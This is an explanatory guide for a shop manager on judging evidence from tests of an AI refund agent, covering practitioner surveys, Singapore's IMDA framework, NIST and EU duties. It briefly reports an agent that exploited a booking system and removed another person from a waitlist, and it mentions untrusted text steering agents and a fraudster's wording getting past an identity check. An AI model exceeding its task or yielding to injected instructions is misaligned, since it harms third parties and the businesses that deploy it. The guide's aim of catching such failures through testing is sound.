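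## Judging whether an agent has been tested well enough

The engineers now have results from component tests, simulated conversations, a release gate and a canary. The shop's operations manager, who did not run those tests, has to decide whether they are good enough. She answers for the refund budget and has to explain mistakes to customers. Common practice at other firms is a weak guide to what she should accept.

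### What teams do in practice

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation methods, which allowed several answers. Of those 31, 23 (74%) named human evaluation, 16 (52%) judge models and 13 (42%) fixed rules. With so few answers, the true share of similar teams using human evaluation could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

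"Human evaluation" here covers both experts checking answers during development and people approving an agent's proposals in live use, so the 74% is not the share of teams that had people test the agent before release. Approval can stop a wrong refund, but the shop doesn't learn from it how the agent would behave without approval.

In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no formal test set, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. The other five teams built their own sets, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams lacked test sets partly because collecting and labelling data in regulated fields took months. Slow feedback was another reason. Teams with AI agents for insurance learned of errors only through later consequences, such as financial losses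 or delayed approvals for patients.

The sample leans towards successful teams and the researchers' own contacts. Pan and colleagues began with large technology companies in their professional network, then widened the search. They distributed the survey through events at Berkeley, online groups and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They studied only agents that had reached users, so the results can't show whether teams without test sets fail more often. They present the findings as evidence of how practitioners work and warn against treating them as fixed rates. Practice may also have changed in the year since.

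*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, from September 2026, covers 157 open-source agents that each had at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Reviewers read the documentation, code, settings and tests in each repository. They recorded where the agent could act, what limited its actions, which tests existed, and where ordinary behaviour could lead to a sensitive action. They had to support every label with a visible file, so the findings depend less on memory than survey answers do.

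| Kind of test | Projects, of 157 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary software tests** | 137 (87.3%) | OpenHands checks that it cleans up old sandboxes. |
| **Boundary tests**, for actions the agent must not take | 95 (60.5%) | Browser Use checks that it blocks prohibited websites. |
| **Tests of the agent's choices over one or more steps** | 78 (49.7%) | Gemini CLI checks that the agent picks the expected tools. |
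| **Adversarial tests**, such as hidden instructions | 8 (5.1%) | Hermes Agent tests its scheduled tools against them. |

The third row overstates how many projects test for multi-step failures, because it includes projects that merely contain a benchmark script. The last row is the most worrying. Among projects where a web page, file or other untrusted text could steer the agent towards a sensitive action, 97.8% had no visible adversarial tests.

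The existence of a test is weak evidence that it is effective. The reviewers recorded whether tests existed but did not measure whether they would catch a fault. A project with one boundary test counts the same as a project with hundreds, and the developers may never run any of these tests. Xiong and colleagues, who did measure this on ten popular agents, found that the tests missed about two-thirds of the faults inserted in code that depends on the model. The count can also understate testing, because a company may keep its best tests in a private repository. The reviewers used a language model to help find candidate files and did not measure how well they agreed with one another, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

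### Voluntary guidance and legal duties

The manager also needs to know which tests the law requires. Most official documents about testing agents are voluntary, so ignoring them does not by itself break the law.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is among the most specific of these. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the digital ministry's January 22 announcement, describes it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises. IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it on June 5.

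IMDA recommends testing before deployment whether the agent completes its tasks and follows procedures, including asking for human approval. It also recommends testing whether the agent calls the right tools with the right permissions and inputs, and how it responds to errors and unusual cases. IMDA's January version recommends that the tests cover the entire workflow, run repeatedly on varied data, and take place in an environment that resembles production. Agents that work together need tests both individually and as a group.

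IMDA suggests limiting who uses the agent at release, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. The shop could first let trained staff use the agent on customers' behalf. The shop should also decide in advance which monitoring alerts stop the agent at once and which can wait for a scheduled review. Version 1.5 adds that an action should be denied by default when the approval system fails, so a $240 refund waits if nobody is at work to approve it.

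A more practical document followed in October. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, describes a starter kit for checking both the outcome an agent reaches and how it got there. At the launch, the head of IMDA mentioned an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have missed the removal.

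IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. Chee reports that the accreditation assesses a company's competence, track record and finances. It does not certify the agents the company tests, so the manager would still have to read the company's test report. The guidance is also likely to change, since CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous systems.

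The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework for AI in general, in January 2023. Its "Measure" function calls for documenting test sets, metrics and tools, for demonstrating performance under conditions similar to deployment, and for monitoring the system and its components in production. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. IMDA aligned its earlier starter kit for language-model applications with both documents. Neither NIST document sets a pass mark that the shop could adopt.

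The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in recruitment or credit scoring. The provider of such a system must test it before release against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. After release, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

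Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A team building such a system should check which date is in force before planning around the later one. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk class, though the Act separately requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

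Other laws apply whether or not an AI-specific rule does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong fare information that its website's chatbot gave a customer. A shop that sells to the public can't assume that someone else is responsible for its agent's mistakes, even if the agent passed every recommended test.

### Reviewing the refund agent's test file

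Bird & Bird (2026), an international law firm, recommends that organisations compare their agents with the Singapore framework and look for gaps. The manager can review the test file in a similar way, but she needs to know what to ask for at each stage and level, and what should make her send the file back.

| | Evidence to ask for | Reasons to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Design stage, component level** | Results for each tool, including runs with injected faults. Results for the guardrail at and around its limit, and for the policy search on marked questions. | The simulated tools always work, or the tests still pass with the guardrail switched off. |
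| **Design stage, system level** | Results for every task over repeated trials, a count of forbidden actions, and the judge's errors compared with human labels. | The file contains only an average, the engineers chose the limits after seeing the results, or no task requires a refusal. |
| **Production stage, component level** | Error rates and guardrail blocks since release, with the alert limits and a record of what happened after each alert. | Nobody can name the person who receives the alerts. |
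| **Production stage, system level** | Payments matched with traces, a failure rate from a random sample, a list of incidents, and the date of the last practice rollback. | The only evidence is customer ratings, or the sample contains only complaints. |
| **Every test** | The exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, policy and guardrail. | The versions are missing or differ from those now in use. |

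She should read 20 recorded passes at random rather than rely on the team's summary alone. If one in ten recorded passes is wrong, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰). She should choose the 20 herself, because the engineers will naturally remember the runs that went well.

She can also ask an engineer to switch off the identity check in the sandbox and rerun the tests. If the tests still pass, they were not testing the check. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study* recommends a test of this kind for every route to a sensitive action. In 152 of its 157 projects, more than one route led to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. For example, if the refund agent also answers email, the identity check has to work for email too.

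Records of human approval need the same scrutiny. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify the agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Suppose staff approved all 400 refunds above $100 last month, typically in four seconds each. Four seconds is too short to open the order and compare it with the complaint, so the approvals are not evidence that the refunds were correct, even if they all were. The manager could have someone recheck 50 of them without seeing the first decision.

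#### Good parts and no complete run

Suppose the file shows that the order lookup passed every test, the policy search found 97% of the relevant passages, the model chose the right refund in 98% of saved conversations, and the guardrail made no errors. Suppose also that the file contains no test of the whole agent.

None of these tests covers the handover from one part to the next, so the manager can't calculate the agent's success rate from their scores. For example, while the customer looks for the emailed code, the harness may keep her account in memory but lose the order number. The model then has to guess between the $64 kettle and the $64 toaster.

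She should reject the file, particularly because the missing evidence is cheap to collect. Running three trials of each of 200 tasks would take an hour and cost $60 at the prices used earlier. If there isn't time to do that as scheduled, she should delay the release until the afternoon.

#### A high average and one forbidden action

Suppose the agent succeeded in 96% of 1,000 simulated conversations, but in one it paid a refund before verifying the customer. The engineers point out that the old version averaged only 90%.

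At the shop's 2,000 conversations a day, one case in 1,000 would mean two unverified refunds daily. The result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 0.56%, or 11 a day. The rate in live use could be even higher, because simulated customers don't learn from each other. Once a real fraudster finds wording that gets past the identity check, other people may repeat it all day.

The engineers offer to run another 1,000 trials. If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that all of them will be clean, so a clean rerun proves little by itself. The manager should also ask for the trace, an explanation of the cause, a code change that makes the action impossible, and a test that fails without that change. After the rerun, she can consider the higher success rate again.

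#### The tested version and the one in use

In another file, every test passes, but the test report lists the guardrail's limit as $100 and the live settings page shows $1,000. A colleague raised the limit for a holiday sale so that large refunds would not wait until Monday. No test covered the new setting, and a $240 refund for a coffee machine now goes out without approval.

The tests were sound, but their results apply to a different agent. A similar mismatch delayed diagnosis of the Claude Code problems in spring 2026, when Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public. In version 1.5, IMDA recommends defining which changes trigger a review, partly because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.

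Restoring the $100 limit solves the shop's immediate problem. If the higher limit is intentional, the engineers have to repeat the guardrail tests and add tasks with refunds between $100 and $1,000. The person responsible for refunds also has to accept the larger possible loss. The rest of the results remain valid as long as the other versions match. If the traces record both versions and settings such as this limit, a program can compare them with the test report and block the release when they differ.

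### How much testing is proportionate

Some agents don't need all this evidence. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends matching the extent of testing and the thresholds to the system's risks. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* states that a clinical application should have a lower tolerance for error than a customer service chatbot. IMDA rejects a universal baseline and leaves each organisation to set its own.

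The framework assesses an agent's risk by what the agent can do, whether its actions can be undone, and how much it decides without people. Version 1.5 adds the system's complexity and its reliance on outside suppliers. The shop can apply these criteria to two agents, one that only answers questions about orders and its existing agent, which pays refunds.

| | Read-only assistant | Refund agent |
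|---|---|---|
| **Serious mistakes** | It shows one customer's order to another, or misstates the refund period. | It can make the same mistakes, and it can pay the wrong person, the wrong amount or twice. |
| **Can the shop undo them?** | It can correct an answer, but not a disclosure. | It can recover some payments, with effort. |
| **Before release** | An attempt to change data with the assistant's own login, which must fail. Attempts to see other people's orders. Fifty questions with known answers. | All the design-stage evidence in the manager's list. |
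| **Release** | Straight to a canary. | A shadow run, then approval mode, then a canary. |
| **After release** | A sample of answers each week, and alerts for unusual access to data. | Payments matched with traces every night, alerts, and a daily sample. |

Checking that an attempt to change data fails saves the most work. If the database itself refuses changes from the assistant's login, engineers don't need thousands of conversations to estimate how often the model would try to make them. Limiting an agent's permissions also lets some firms put it into use before they have a thorough test set. In one of Pan and colleagues' case studies, an agent that investigates faults in live systems is only allowed to write bug reports, which engineers then review.

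Read-only access doesn't remove every risk, however, and an agent that only answers questions can need stricter controls than one that changes files inside the company. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's case studies, built an agent that answers outsiders' questions about the company and its products. Staff check each message before it reaches the agent, because the sender could try to extract trade secrets.

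A rough estimate of losses can help decide how much to spend on testing. Suppose 0.5% of refunds are wrong and each costs the shop $64. With 700 refunds a day, this comes to about $82,000 a year, so several weeks of an engineer's time could easily pay for itself. A small shop with 20 refunds a day would lose about $2,300 a year. The calculation works for frequent, minor mistakes but is little help with a data breach, because the shop can't estimate the probability of one from a few hundred trials.

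#### The case against heavy requirements for small teams

The small shop's owner could reasonably object to the manager's list. A sandbox, a simulated customer and a set of labelled conversations cost about as much for 20 refunds a day as for 700, so the cost per refund is 35 times as high. If two people have to produce all this evidence, they may spend their time writing documents instead of reading traces, which would probably find more faults. If the requirements are too expensive, the shop may buy an agent from a supplier and know even less about how it was tested. There is also little published evidence that teams with a fuller test file cause less harm. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had put agents into use without a formal test set.

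These are good arguments against applying one list to everyone, but weaker ones for exempting small teams, because a team's size doesn't limit the harm its agent can do. Two people can write a refund agent that 1,000 shops install, and a customer whose address it reveals is harmed as much as if a large company had written it. The interviewed teams' success doesn't settle the question either, because the study left out agents that never reached users.

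Requirements should therefore depend on what the agent can do and how many people it affects. A small team can also give the agent less freedom, which becomes impractical at scale. If a person approves every refund and each approval takes a minute, 20 refunds a day take 20 minutes, while 700 take almost 12 hours.

Because a tired owner can approve a bad request, the small shop still needs 50 test tasks taken from past complaints, checks of the guardrail and the identity rule, a log that the agent can't edit, and a nightly comparison with the payment records. Three trials of each task cost $15. If the owner later wants the agent to pay small refunds by itself, she can draw the next test tasks from the requests she has approved and rejected.
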